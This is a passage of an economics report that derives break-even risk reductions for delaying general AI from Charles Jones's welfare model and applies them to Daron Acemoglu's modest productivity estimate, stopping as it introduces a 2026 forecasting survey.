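# Modest and explosive growth forecasts in calculations of whether to delay AI

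## How a delay calculation finds its break-even point

A delay calculation compares the benefits people lose when general AI arrives later with the risk of catastrophe that the delay removes. General AI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and a catastrophe means human extinction or an equally irreversible loss. The method comes from the economics of growth and of life-saving policy, and it gained a practical use in 2026 with proposals to slow down the leading AI companies. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of those companies, argues that slower gains in capability could allow an extra year or two for safety research and testing. Gan (2026) reports this argument in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and adds that extra time has value only if safety research turns it into protection.

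The break-even risk reduction is the fall in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, that would exactly make up for the losses from waiting. A delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than this.

The cost of delay depends on how much AI would help the economy, and forecasts of this differ by a factor of several hundred. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than one percent to productivity over ten years, or under 0.1 percentage points a year. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, reports that Tom Davidson's 2021 report gave a tentative 30 percent chance that growth would exceed 30 percent a year for at least a decade, starting before 2100.

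### What a small cut in risk is worth

Lost benefits are measured in dollars and catastrophes in deaths, so comparing them requires a common unit. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying and does not put a price on any particular person. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate it. Researchers ask a representative sample what they would pay to lower their chance of dying this year by a small amount, often 1 in 10,000, or they observe how much people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in that group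 is $10 million.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, applied this measure to AI risk in two papers. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asked how much danger of extinction faster growth could justify. The second paper was *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025). US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. This is more than a year of American output per head, about $85,000, but it is reasonable because the comparison is with the whole of a remaining life, which is forty years or more for the average adult.

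The rule scales down in proportion. Cutting risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 a person, and cutting it by 0.01 points, the size of risk the surveys ask about, is worth $1,000. These values are enough for a crude delay calculation. If a year without general AI costs the average American $1,000, the delay breaks even when it cuts risk by 0.01 points. If the year costs $20,000, the delay has to cut risk by 0.2 points.

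The $10 million figure is uncertain. Shulman and Thornley give the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2021 as $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, and the crude break-even is inversely proportional to the value chosen. Behaviour in the Covid-19 pandemic provides a looser check. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output, or roughly $3,400 a head, mostly by staying at home, when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. The $10 million rule would have justified giving up $30,000 a head. However, Jones does not regard the 4 percent as optimal, and the lockdowns removed only part of the danger, so the episode is weak evidence of the correct value. It does show that a rich country will accept a visible economic loss to lower a risk of well under one percent.

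Extending these estimates from one person's death to everyone's is harder. The surveys and the wage data concern risks that people run separately, while an AI catastrophe would kill them together. Jones's model treats a one-in-ten chance of extinction as exactly as bad as the certain death of one person in ten, though he concedes that many people find the first much worse. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give a reason why those people might be right: a family can survive the death of a member because people have children, but no family would survive extinction. If extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, each percentage point cut from its probability is worth more than $100,000, and the true break-even point is lower than the calculated one.

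### Income for richer people, and income that comes later

Counting dollars works for small benefits, but not when AI might make people ten or fifty times richer, because the later dollars do less good than the first ones. An extra thousand dollars matters a great deal to a poor person and less to a rich one, as Jones points out in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from his Stanford institute, SIEPR. Economists therefore convert consumption into utility, a measure of how well off it makes people, and add up utility instead of money.

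How fast extra income loses its value depends on the curvature, written gamma. When gamma is 1, the logarithmic case, every doubling of income does the same amount of good, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 is worth as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000. When gamma is 2, each doubling does half as much good as the one before it, so utility has an upper limit however much income grows.

Where the ceiling lies depends on how good life is already. Jones spreads the $10 million over forty remaining years, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. He sets average consumption at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. With today's consumption as the unit, utility per year is then

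u = 7 − 1/c  at gamma 2

u = 6 + log c  at gamma 1

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's and log is the natural logarithm. Both start at 6. At gamma 2 a doubling of consumption lifts utility to 6.5, a 55-fold increase to 6.98, and infinite riches to 7. At gamma 1 the 55-fold increase lifts it to 10, and there is no limit.

In Jones's simplest example, the best length of time to use AI depends heavily on gamma. AI brings growth of 10 percent a year and a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use, and society decides how long to leave it running. If gamma is 1, the best choice is forty years, which carries a one-in-three chance of killing everybody. Raising gamma to 2 shortens that to four and a half years and lowers the chance to 4 percent.

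Growiec and Prettner run their model with gamma at 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2, which cover the range of reasonable estimates. They prefer values above 1 because most of the empirical work on individuals points there. Jones also leans toward values above 1, but on theoretical grounds. At gamma 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any gamble short of certain extinction, which he finds unappealing. The evidence is weaker than this agreement suggests. Growiec and Prettner warn that gamma in such models both describes how people spread their spending over a lifetime and determines how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Nobody knows whether the same number fits both, and they call the second use "uncharted territory". It is prudent to run the calculation with both gamma 2, which is closer to the usual estimates, and gamma 1, the case most favorable to AI.

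Most people would rather have a good thing now than next year, and economists express this preference as a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which future welfare counts for less. Jones uses an effective discount rate of 2 percent. One percent is impatience minus the birth rate, which is subtracted because people born later will share in future welfare. The other one percent is mortality, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years. At 2 percent, a benefit 35 years away counts half as much as the same benefit today, and the whole endless future counts as much as fifty years of the present.

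Government practice doesn't help much in settling the rate. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Environmental Protection Agency discounts at 2 and 3 percent a year, while the White House office that reviews regulations tells agencies to use 3 and 7. Those rates also apply to money, which loses value over time partly because people expect to be richer later. The 2 percent rate in Jones's model applies to welfare itself, and gamma accounts for the effect of being richer separately.

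### Jones's formula for now or never

With utility and discounting in hand, Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive in every future year, each year with its discount. The total, U, depends on how fast consumption grows. For gamma above 1 his integral has a closed solution, which, per person alive today and with today's consumption as the unit, comes to

U(g) = (6 + B) / r − B / (r + (gamma − 1) × g),  with B = 1 / (gamma − 1)

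Here g is the growth rate of consumption and r is the effective discount rate. The expression is easier to read when gamma is 2 and B is 1. The first term, 7 / 0.02 = 350, is the welfare people would have if they lived at the ceiling from the first day. The second term is the welfare they lose by starting below it. Today the shortfall is 1; growth shrinks it each year, and discounting shrinks it further. In this model, AI can only close the gap sooner.

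These are the settings that Jones uses:

| Setting | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Growth without AI | 2 percent a year | US growth over the past 150 years |
| Effective discount rate | 2 percent a year | 1 percent impatience less births, 1 percent mortality |
| Value of a year of life | 6 years of average consumption | $250,000 against $40,000 |

Jones assumes growth of 10 percent a year with AI. He calls this rate extraordinarily rapid and chooses it to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

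Without AI, the shortfall lowers welfare by 1 / (0.02 + 0.02) = 25, from 350 to 325. With AI, it lowers welfare by only 1 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, to 341.7. Welfare is measured in years of today's average consumption, so growing five times as fast forever is worth 16.7 years of consumption to each person now alive. At $40,000 a year, that is about $670,000, but it is about a twentieth of everything else that people stand to lose.

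Jones then supposes that adopting AI carries a one-time risk: with some probability every human dies at once, and otherwise growth goes to 10 percent. Adoption is worth the gamble as long as the chance of survival times U with AI is greater than U without AI. The highest acceptable risk, the adopt-or-never cutoff, follows directly:

cutoff = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

In the example, the break-even chance of extinction is 1 − 325 / 341.7, or 4.9 percent. A planner with these preferences would accept a 4 percent chance of extinction in exchange for 10 percent growth but refuse a 6 percent chance.

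The closed form above divides by zero when gamma is 1, and Jones keeps gamma above 1 throughout this part of his paper. Welfare is still easy to sum directly. It equals 6 / r + g / r², which gives 350 without AI and 550 with it, for a cutoff of 36.4 percent. Jones's own result for a gamma of 1.01 is 35.0 percent, which is about as close as it should be.

The rest of the calculation depends on the multiple of six, which assumes American consumption of $40,000 per person. Jones's 2025 paper puts consumption at $56,000, which makes a $250,000 year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption. With life valued less relative to income, the cutoff at a gamma of 2 rises from 4.9 to 6.3 percent. The choice of gamma matters much more.

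### From never to later

A cutoff compares adopting AI today with never adopting it, but hardly anyone who proposes a slowdown of a year or two wants to forgo AI forever. Jones remarks that it may be best to delay AI while the risk can still be reduced, but he leaves that case out of his analysis. The delay formula below and the figures derived from it are this report's extension of his model.

Let general AI arrive D years late and let nothing else change. Consumption grows at 2 percent during the wait and at 10 percent afterwards. What happens to the gain of 16.7? It starts D years later, so discounting takes 2 percent a year off it. People have also become richer in the meantime, by 2 percent a year, and at gamma 2 the same proportional boost does richer people less good, which takes off another 2 percent a year. At gamma 1 the second effect disappears, because there a given percentage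 rise in income is worth the same to everybody. The yearly rate at which the gain shrinks is therefore

k = effective discount rate + (gamma − 1) × growth without AI

or 4 percent at gamma 2 and 2 percent at gamma 1. After D years the gain has shrunk to exp(−kD) of its original size, exp being the exponential function, which compounds the loss continuously. The cost of the delay is the part that has gone: the original gain times 1 − exp(−kD).

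On the other side of the ledger stands the risk. If catastrophe wipes out a future worth U(with AI), each percentage point taken off its probability is worth one percent of that future. At the break-even point the two sides are equal, and dividing the cost of the delay by U(with AI) gives the risk reduction that pays for it. Now the original gain divided by U(with AI) is nothing other than Jones's cutoff. Hence

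break-even risk reduction = cutoff × (1 − exp(−kD))

At gamma 2, a one-year delay loses 16.7 × (1 − exp(−0.04)) = 0.65 years of consumption. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth 3.42 years of consumption, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.65 / 3.42 = 0.19 points. A drop from 2 percent to 1.8 percent, for example, would be about enough to justify postponing growth at five times the average American rate of the past 150 years. At gamma 1, the same delay would have to lower the risk by 0.72 points to break even.

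| Growth of 10 percent with AI | Gamma 2 | Gamma 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare without AI (years of consumption) | 325 | 350 |
| Welfare with AI (years of consumption) | 341.7 | 550 |
| Adopt-or-never cutoff | 4.9 percent | 36.4 percent |
| Yearly shrinkage of the gain, k | 4 percent | 2 percent |
| Break-even for a delay of one year | 0.19 points | 0.72 points |
| Break-even for a delay of ten years | 1.6 points | 6.6 points |

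A ten-year delay loses less than ten times as much as a one-year delay, because each further year removes the same fraction of a gain that has already shrunk. As the delay grows without limit, exp(−kD) falls to zero and the break-even approaches the cutoff, as it should, because an endless delay is the same as never adopting AI.

Greater curvature (a higher gamma) has two opposing effects on the cutoff. It raises k, so each year of waiting loses a larger share of the gain, but it also makes the gain far smaller. The second effect is much stronger. When gamma rises from 1 to 2, the yearly loss doubles as a share of the gain, yet the cutoff falls to less than a seventh of its value at gamma 1.

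The dollar rule from the value of a statistical life gives an independent check on the size of these numbers. At $40,000 a year, 0.65 years of consumption is about $26,000 a person, which at $100,000 a point would require a cut of 0.26 points. The formula gives a somewhat lower figure, 0.19, because it counts more than one remaining lifetime. It includes the whole population, with future births, over an endless and growing future, and it values that future with AI at 341.7 years of consumption, or $13.7 million, for each person alive today.

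When the benefit of AI is income, impatience also raises the break-even point, because impatient people lose more by waiting and so need a larger cut in risk to make up for it. At gamma 2, the one-year break-even rises to 0.33 points if the effective discount rate is 4 percent instead of 2, and drops to 0.10 if the rate is 1 percent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts years of life instead of income and finds that discounting can favour waiting, because the extra years are far off and a failed launch kills at once.

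Bostrom and Houlden had already studied delay using a different method. They assume a rate at which safety work lowers the risk, then calculate whether a pause is worthwhile or how long the best one would last. Houlden, for instance, assumes that a six-month pause lowers the annual risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, with AI growth at 30 percent a year. The pause is not worthwhile in most of his cases, and the exceptions have low curvature. This appears to be the reverse of the table above, where low curvature increases the loss from delay. The difference probably arises because his planner can shut the AI down again. At high curvature, the planner does so after a short run, which leaves little total risk for the pause to reduce.

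Calculating a break-even figure doesn't require guessing how fast safety research will progress. This is useful because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The figure shows how much a delay must reduce the risk to break even, and anyone who argues for the delay then has to argue that safety research can achieve that reduction.

### The assumptions behind the formula

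The formula applies to a delay that only postpones AI's benefits, after which AI brings the same growth it would have brought earlier. A delay that permanently crippled the technology would sacrifice more of the benefits. Competition is more likely to complicate the calculation. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers stood still. After that, a country that keeps waiting may no longer control when general AI arrives or how carefully it is developed, and the risk might not fall at all.

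Jones also treats catastrophe as a single event at the moment of adoption, which combines two kinds of danger that Gan separates. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger system, whatever the speed, while state hazard builds up with every month that a given system is in use. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard keeps accumulating. The break-even formula therefore fits a delay that begins before dangerous systems are in use better than a slowdown among systems that are already dangerous. For such a slowdown, the risk that accumulates during the wait has to be subtracted from the risk reduction.

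The starting risk also has to be small, because valuing each percentage point at one percent of U(with AI) ignores the benefit of a year of waiting without a catastrophe. When the risk is large, that safe year lowers the break-even point.

Finally, the benefit in the formula is only what general AI would add to the tools people already have. Chatbots, coding assistants and protein-folding programs stay in use during the delay, so their contribution belongs to growth without general AI. Forecasts seldom make this distinction, and many cover AI of every kind. A calculation that uses such a forecast unadjusted counts benefits that people would keep as losses from the delay. With a modest forecast the correction is simple, because the break-even risk reduction is nearly proportional to the extra growth. If half of the predicted gain comes from existing tools, the risk reduction needed to justify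 a delay is about half as large.

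## Acemoglu's estimate of under one percent in ten years

The lowest of the well-known forecasts comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a winner of the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. His paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined, by at most 0.66 percent in the United States over ten years. A 2024 Marginal Revolution blog post on the first draft, also titled *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, quotes 0.71 percent. The final version appeared in *Economic Policy* in 2025.

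Acemoglu gets his estimate by multiplying four numbers. Readers who doubt one of them can replace it and see how much the result changes, so the estimate is a useful first case for the delay formula even for those who think it is far too low.

### From single tasks to the whole economy

Acemoglu describes the economy as a long list of tasks, such as answering a customer's question or checking an invoice, which together produce everything people buy. For each task, firms use labour or capital, whichever is cheaper. Capital includes software as well as machinery. When AI makes capital cheaper than labour for another task, firms switch that task from people to machines.

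In this model, AI can raise output in four ways. It can automate tasks that people do now. It can help people with tasks they still do, for example by writing a program's standard routines while the programmer plans and debugs. It can make machines better at tasks they already do, such as IT security. It can also create new tasks and products. The 0.66 percent estimate covers only the first two.

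To add up the savings, Acemoglu uses a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose a task accounts for 2 percent of GDP and AI lets firms do it at 10 percent lower cost. The economy then saves 10 percent of 2 percent, or 0.2 percent of its resources. According to Hulten's theorem, this product is the whole effect on productivity, as long as the improvement is small and markets are competitive. One might expect further gains as workers move to other tasks and prices adjust. But competitive firms have already put workers and machines where they earn the most, so moving a few of them elsewhere changes total output by next to nothing. Adding up all the affected tasks gives

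TFP gain = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

A large improvement in a small part of the economy therefore has a small effect. If AI halved the cost of a task that makes up 1 percent of GDP, productivity would rise by roughly half a percent. The theorem is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the improvement grows. It works well enough for Acemoglu's inputs, which amount to a saving of 14 percent on about a twentieth of the economy, but it would be a poor guide to the effects of a technology that took over most intellectual work.

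### Where the 0.66 percent comes from

Acemoglu starts with the share of work that AI could do at all. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to rate 19,265 task descriptions from a US database of occupations. Each rating is an estimate of how much of the task a language model could do with the help of software that developers might later build around it. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed to AI if its rating is above 50 percent. He weights each occupation by its total wages and finds that exposed tasks make up 20 percent of the US wage bill, which he treats as 20 percent of GDP.

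The ratings do not show when firms will use AI or whether it will be profitable. Acemoglu therefore uses a study by Svanberg and colleagues (2024) of computer vision, which lets software recognise what is in an image. They estimate that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of the exposed vision tasks within ten years. Acemoglu applies this figure to writing, programming and every other exposed task because he has no comparable estimate for them, and he concedes that this is "not an innocuous step". Multiplying 20 percent by 23 percent gives 4.6 percent of GDP.

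In an op-ed for Fortune (2024), Acemoglu explained why he expects AI to affect so little work within a decade. Construction, cleaning and craft work involve too much contact with the physical world, while psychiatry, much of entertainment and academia have a central social element. AI could help physicians with diagnosis, but the models would have to be much more reliable.

Acemoglu bases his estimate of the cost saving on two experiments. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave office workers short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let some of them use ChatGPT-3.5. Those with ChatGPT finished 40 percent faster, and their work scored 18 percent higher for quality. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a company that gave an AI assistant to some of its customer service staff. These workers resolved queries 14 percent faster on average, although the best fifth did not improve. Acemoglu averages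 the 40 and 14 percent to get a cost saving of 27 percent, leaving out changes in quality.

Saving 27 percent of labour costs reduces total costs by less than 27 percent, because firms also pay for capital. In the industries where the exposed tasks occur, labour accounts for 53.5 percent of costs, so the overall saving is 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4 percent.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
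| Tasks exposed to AI | 20 percent of GDP | GPT-4's ratings, weighted by wages |
| Exposed tasks worth automating within ten years | 23 percent | A study of computer vision |
| Labour cost saved in those tasks | 27 percent | Average of two experiments |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5 percent | US industry accounts |

The product of the four is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

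Spread evenly over ten years, this is 0.066 percentage points a year, close to Acemoglu's own yearly figure of 0.064. An economy that would otherwise grow at 2 percent a year would grow at just under 2.07 percent during that decade.

Acemoglu tests two changes to the inputs. He first adds a third experiment, in which Peng and colleagues (2023) found that programmers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, wrote a simple web server 55.8 percent faster. He leaves it out of the main estimate because the assistant had extensive training on exactly this kind of job. Including it raises the overall saving to 19.3 percent and the TFP gain to 0.89 percent. He then supposes that the cost of AI falls quickly, so that firms can profitably automate 30 percent of exposed tasks instead of 23, which also gives a gain of about 0.9 percent. Both changes together would give about 1.2 percent, which is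 still small compared with the forecasts he is disputing.

### Why harder tasks lower the figure

The experiments measured AI on tasks that suit it. Acemoglu calls a task easy to learn if it has a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome. Examples are boiling an egg and checking the identity of someone locked out of a computer account. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard to learn, because the right answer depends on a long medical history and there is no large set of confirmed diagnoses and cures to learn from. An AI system therefore has to learn from what doctors usually do, and Acemoglu expects it to end up about as good as the average doctor, which limits the saving.

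To find out how many exposed tasks are easy, Acemoglu and his research assistant sorted the verbs and activities in the task descriptions by hand. They listed "count" and "transcribe" as easy, and "diagnose" and "advise" as hard. They also classified 500 exposed tasks directly and trained a statistical model to extend these judgments to all 4,089. About 73 percent of the exposed work, measured by wages, was classified as easy.

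No experiment had measured savings on the hard tasks, so Acemoglu assumes a labour saving of 7 percent, half of what the customer service study found. After adjusting for labour's share, that is 3.7 percent of total costs. The easy tasks contribute 0.48 percent to productivity and the hard ones 0.05 percent, for a total of 0.53 percent. The assumed 7 percent hardly affects this total, which would be 0.48 percent even with no savings on the hard tasks.

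He considers 0.53 percent the more reasonable figure and suspects it is also too high. Fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and many of the exposed tasks take place in small and medium-sized firms, which tend to adopt slowly. Reorganising a company around a new technology also costs money before it brings any return. Acemoglu cites research finding that this unproductive phase lasted at least twenty years for earlier digital technologies.

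### GDP rises more than welfare does

When AI makes production more efficient, firms also invest more, so GDP rises by more than TFP. Acemoglu first assumes that the capital stock grows in proportion to output. Since capital earns 43 percent of income, each 1 percent increase in TFP then raises GDP by 1.75 percent, for a ten-year gain in GDP of 0.93 to 1.16 percent. If firms invest as much in response to AI as they did in earlier waves of automation, the range is 1.4 to 1.56 percent.

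The larger GDP figures would exaggerate the cost of a delay. People give up some consumption to pay for extra investment, so part of the additional GDP does not make them better off. Acemoglu regards TFP as the relevant number for welfare, and the delay calculation below uses it too.

Some of what AI adds to GDP might do harm. Acemoglu illustrates this with a study of social media by Bursztyn and colleagues (2023). College students valued a month's use of TikTok or Instagram at $53 on average, but would have paid $19 to get everyone in their network off the platform. Many used it mainly because others did. On these numbers, every $53 of revenue leaves users $19 worse off, a loss of about 36 percent. Acemoglu applies this ratio to activities worth 2 percent of GDP, including digital advertising and spending on cyberattacks and defences against them, and gets a welfare loss of 0.72 percent.

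That loss should not be taken at face value, because the 2 percent is roughly what these businesses already earn, and nobody knows how much AI will add to that or how much of the addition will be harmful. Acemoglu calls the exercise very speculative and keeps it out of his main estimate. If the loss were that large, it would cancel the whole gain of 0.66 percent, and postponing AI would sacrifice no economic gain.

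### What the estimate leaves out

The omissions on the other side are larger. Acemoglu excludes new products and new kinds of work, although he says these could bring bigger gains than cheaper versions of existing tasks. He leaves them out partly because they are hard to measure. He also thinks the industry is focused on automation and on making money from personal data, and that better uses would require new policies and institutions. For instance, an electrician with a reliable AI adviser could diagnose faults that she can't now, but he doubts that general-purpose chatbots will provide such advice.

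He also excludes improvements to tasks that machines already perform, arguing that generative AI, which produces text and images, affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software automated. This is one of the weaker steps in the paper, because he says elsewhere that his numbers should apply to every kind of AI, and his own examples of such improvements include better IT security and better automated quality control.

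Acemoglu also excludes the two possibilities that matter most for calculating whether to delay AI. He leaves out AI speeding up science, because he does not expect large advances of this sort within ten years. He also does not address AI that transforms the whole economy, which he says "cannot be completely ruled out" but for which he sees no evidence so far. The 0.66 percent is therefore an upper bound only on the savings from the two channels he counts.

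### Old experiments and newer models

The experiments behind the estimate used tools that were soon outdated. Participants in Noy and Zhang's experiment used ChatGPT-3.5, and Copilot ran on a model derived from GPT-3 when Peng and colleagues tested it. Although the exposure ratings allow for better software in the future, the 27 percent saving does not, so the estimate assumes that AI in the early 2030s will save workers about as much time per task as the tools of 2023 did.

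Newer data can produce a much higher estimate. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with an estimate that Anthropic made from records of how people use its model Claude. Anthropic's figure is 1.8 percentage points a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 points after allowing for failed tasks and for bottlenecks elsewhere in the work. Even the lowest of these is more than ten times Acemoglu's yearly figure. Part of the gap exists because Anthropic makes no deduction for unprofitable tasks, reasoning that people who already use Claude for a task must find it worthwhile. That is a fair reason to drop the 23 percent, but it does not show how much those people save.

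Acemoglu has conceded part of this objection. In a podcast summarised in Bug's *Nobelovac upozorava*, he agreed that AI agents, which carry out multi-step work on their own, had improved faster than expected, but said they still fell short in reliability and judgment. He told a *New York Times* panel that it was "very unrealistic" to think agents will do much of the work while people supervise them (Daniel, 2026, *Who will actually thrive in the hybrid A.I.-human work force?*). In May 2026, he told MIT Technology Review that no AI application was yet as easy to use as the programs that spread quickly through offices in the past. He is watching for such applications as a sign that AI's effect on the economy is about to grow.

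Acemoglu's estimates have hardly changed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports them as gains of about 0.55 percent in TFP and 1 to 1.5 percent in GDP over the next decade. In an essay from the autumn of 2026, Acemoglu still estimated that AI would affect 5 percent of tasks and add about 1.5 percent to GDP, though Business Today's *AI won’t take your job anytime soon* quotes him as calling the 5 percent "no more than a guesstimate".

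The reasoning behind the 5 percent seems to have changed. In the paper, only about a quarter of exposed tasks count, because automating the others would not be profitable. In the essay, as Inc. Russia reports it, the quarter reflects how slowly electricity and computers spread. Central power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but only half of factories and homes had electricity in the 1920s. AI might spread even more slowly, because companies have to divide tasks between models and people and retrain their staff.

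This answers the complaint about old data better than anything in the paper, because better models will not raise the ten-year total by much if companies are slow to reorganise. The evidence so far is mixed. In surveys that the economist Nick Bloom presented at Princeton (2026), 91 percent of respondents saw no effect of AI on productivity over three years, while Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, finds the first signs of gains in the national data. But slow adoption only postpones gains. Tasks that firms have not automated after ten years may still be worth automating after twenty or thirty, and a delay calculation includes those years too.

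### The exclusion of research

The objection about science is more serious, because it concerns the method as well as the data. Hulten's theorem weights a task by its share of GDP, and research is a small share. If AI made research much cheaper, the formula would give only a modest saving on laboratories and scientists' salaries. But research is valuable because a discovery lowers costs in other tasks for years afterwards, and a calculation based on one round of savings cannot include this. More powerful AI could also speed up the development of AI, which is how forecasters arrive at predictions of explosive growth.

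In reply, Acemoglu accepts that better AI could change the result. Walsh, in *A new look at the economics of AI*, reports his view that the estimate would be considerably higher if AI affected a larger share of tasks or if models could discover new materials, drugs or services. He told Lichtenberg that for huge gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), but he doubts that AGI is near.

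Acemoglu's disagreement with the forecasters of rapid growth is mostly about when general AI will arrive. If he is right that it won't arrive within the decade, 0.66 percent could be a good forecast of how much AI will raise productivity by the mid-2030s. But we could still infer very little from it about the benefits of general AI, and people might still have most of the tools behind that estimate during a delay.

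### The cost of a year's delay

Suppose that a delay would postpone these gains. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. With AI, it gradually rises above that path for ten years, until it is 0.66 percent higher, and it stays that much higher forever. A one-year delay moves this rise back by a year. For about a decade, people have 0.066 percent less to spend than they would have had, and then they catch up. In total, they lose about two thirds of one percent of one year's consumption, or roughly $260 a person at $40,000 a year, before discounting.

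The exact calculation uses the utility functions and discount rate from Jones's model. At gamma 1, the logarithmic case, it runs as follows:

1. Consumption that is 0.66 percent higher adds log(1.0066) = 0.00658 to each year's utility. Discounted at 2 percent forever, this is worth 0.00658 / 0.02 = 0.329 years of today's consumption.
2. The gain takes ten years to build up, which reduces its value by a factor of (1 − exp(−0.2)) / 0.2 = 0.906. That leaves 0.298 years.
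3. A one-year delay loses the fraction 1 − exp(−0.02) = 0.0198 of this, or 0.0059 years of consumption. At $40,000 a year, that is about $236.
4. Welfare with AI is 350.3 years of consumption. Dividing 0.0059 by 350.3 gives a break-even risk reduction of 0.0017 percentage points.

At gamma 2, the gain shrinks by 4 percent a year instead of 2, so it is worth 0.00656 / 0.04 = 0.164 years if it arrives at once and 0.135 years with the build-up. A one-year delay loses 3.9 percent of the 0.135 years, or 0.0053 years. Dividing that by total welfare of 325.1 gives a loss of 0.0016 percentage points.

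The two results are almost the same, whereas gamma changed the break-even nearly fourfold in the example with 10 percent growth. At gamma 2 the gain is worth about half as much, but each year of delay loses about twice as large a share of it, so the two effects nearly cancel. The ceiling on utility has little influence because a gain of 0.66 percent raises incomes only slightly.

A break-even of 0.0017 points is a chance of about 1 in 60,000. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.998 percent. Using the highest GDP figure, 1.56 percent, instead of TFP would raise the break-even to about 0.004 points. Using the 0.53 percent figure would lower it to about 0.0014 points at gamma 1 and 0.0013 at gamma 2.

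### Ten years of extra growth, or endless extra growth

Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent over ten years is 0.07 percentage points a year, rounded up. That yearly figure is easy to misread as the growth rate in Jones's formula, which assumes that growth lasts forever, while Acemoglu's estimate covers only ten years. Raising the growth rate from 2 to 2.07 percent makes people 0.7 percent richer after ten years, 3.6 percent richer after fifty and more than 7 percent richer after a hundred.

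If the growth is lasting and gamma is 1, welfare rises by 0.0007 / 0.02², or 1.75 years of consumption, from 350 to 351.75. The adopt-or-never cutoff is therefore 1.75 / 351.75, or 0.50 percent. A one-year delay loses 1.98 percent of the gain, so the break-even is 0.50 × 0.0198, or 0.0099 points. If gamma is 2, welfare rises from 325 to 325.43, the cutoff is 0.13 percent, and the break-even is 0.13 × 0.0392, or 0.0052 points.

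| Reading of the estimate | Gamma 1 | Gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-off gain of 0.66 percent: total value, in years of consumption | 0.298 | 0.135 |
| One-off gain: break-even for a one-year delay | 0.0017 points | 0.0016 points |
| Lasting 0.07 points a year: total value, in years of consumption | 1.75 | 0.43 |
| Lasting 0.07 points a year: break-even for a one-year delay | 0.0099 points | 0.0052 points |

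The misreading multiplies the break-even by almost six at gamma 1 and by about three at gamma 2. A one-off gain is equivalent to extra growth that stops after ten years. At a discount rate of 2 percent, those ten years provide only 18 percent of the value of lasting extra growth at gamma 1, and 33 percent at gamma 2, where gains to much richer people in the distant future count for less. Rounding 0.066 up to 0.07 accounts for a small part of the increase.

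Reading the estimate as a one-off gain fits Acemoglu's method. Hulten's theorem gives the cost savings from automating a particular set of tasks, and once firms have automated them, those tasks yield no further savings. For the extra growth to continue, AI would have to keep extending to new tasks or producing discoveries, and Acemoglu's calculation includes neither.

Slow adoption gives a result between the two. If firms automate 23 percent of the exposed tasks in the first ten years, as Acemoglu assumes, and continue at the same pace, they will have automated all of them after about 43 years, and productivity will have risen by 2.9 percent. A one-year delay then breaks even at about 0.005 points at gamma 1 and 0.004 at gamma 2.

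Better models could bring the gains sooner and make them larger. If firms automated every exposed task within ten years and AI saved twice as much labour as in the experiments, productivity would rise by 5.8 percent, nearly nine times Acemoglu's figure. The break-even for a one-year delay would still be about 0.014 points, less than a tenth of the 0.19 points for lasting growth of 10 percent at gamma 2.

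## Forecasts of half a point to two points a year

Some forecasts fall between Acemoglu's estimate and the predictions of explosive growth, with AI adding roughly half a percentage point to two points to annual growth. The best guide to this range is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a large survey that asked economists and AI specialists how fast the US economy would grow at three different levels of AI capability. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) predicted that the results would remain "the best set of estimates we have" for some time.

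The survey is especially useful for a delay calculation because its three levels let us compare growth in a world with very capable AI to growth in a world with only better tools.

### How the survey worked

The sample consists of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and the questions took eight hours on average. Participants first forecast growth on their own view of how AI will develop. They then forecast it again for three scenarios that describe what AI can do by 2030:

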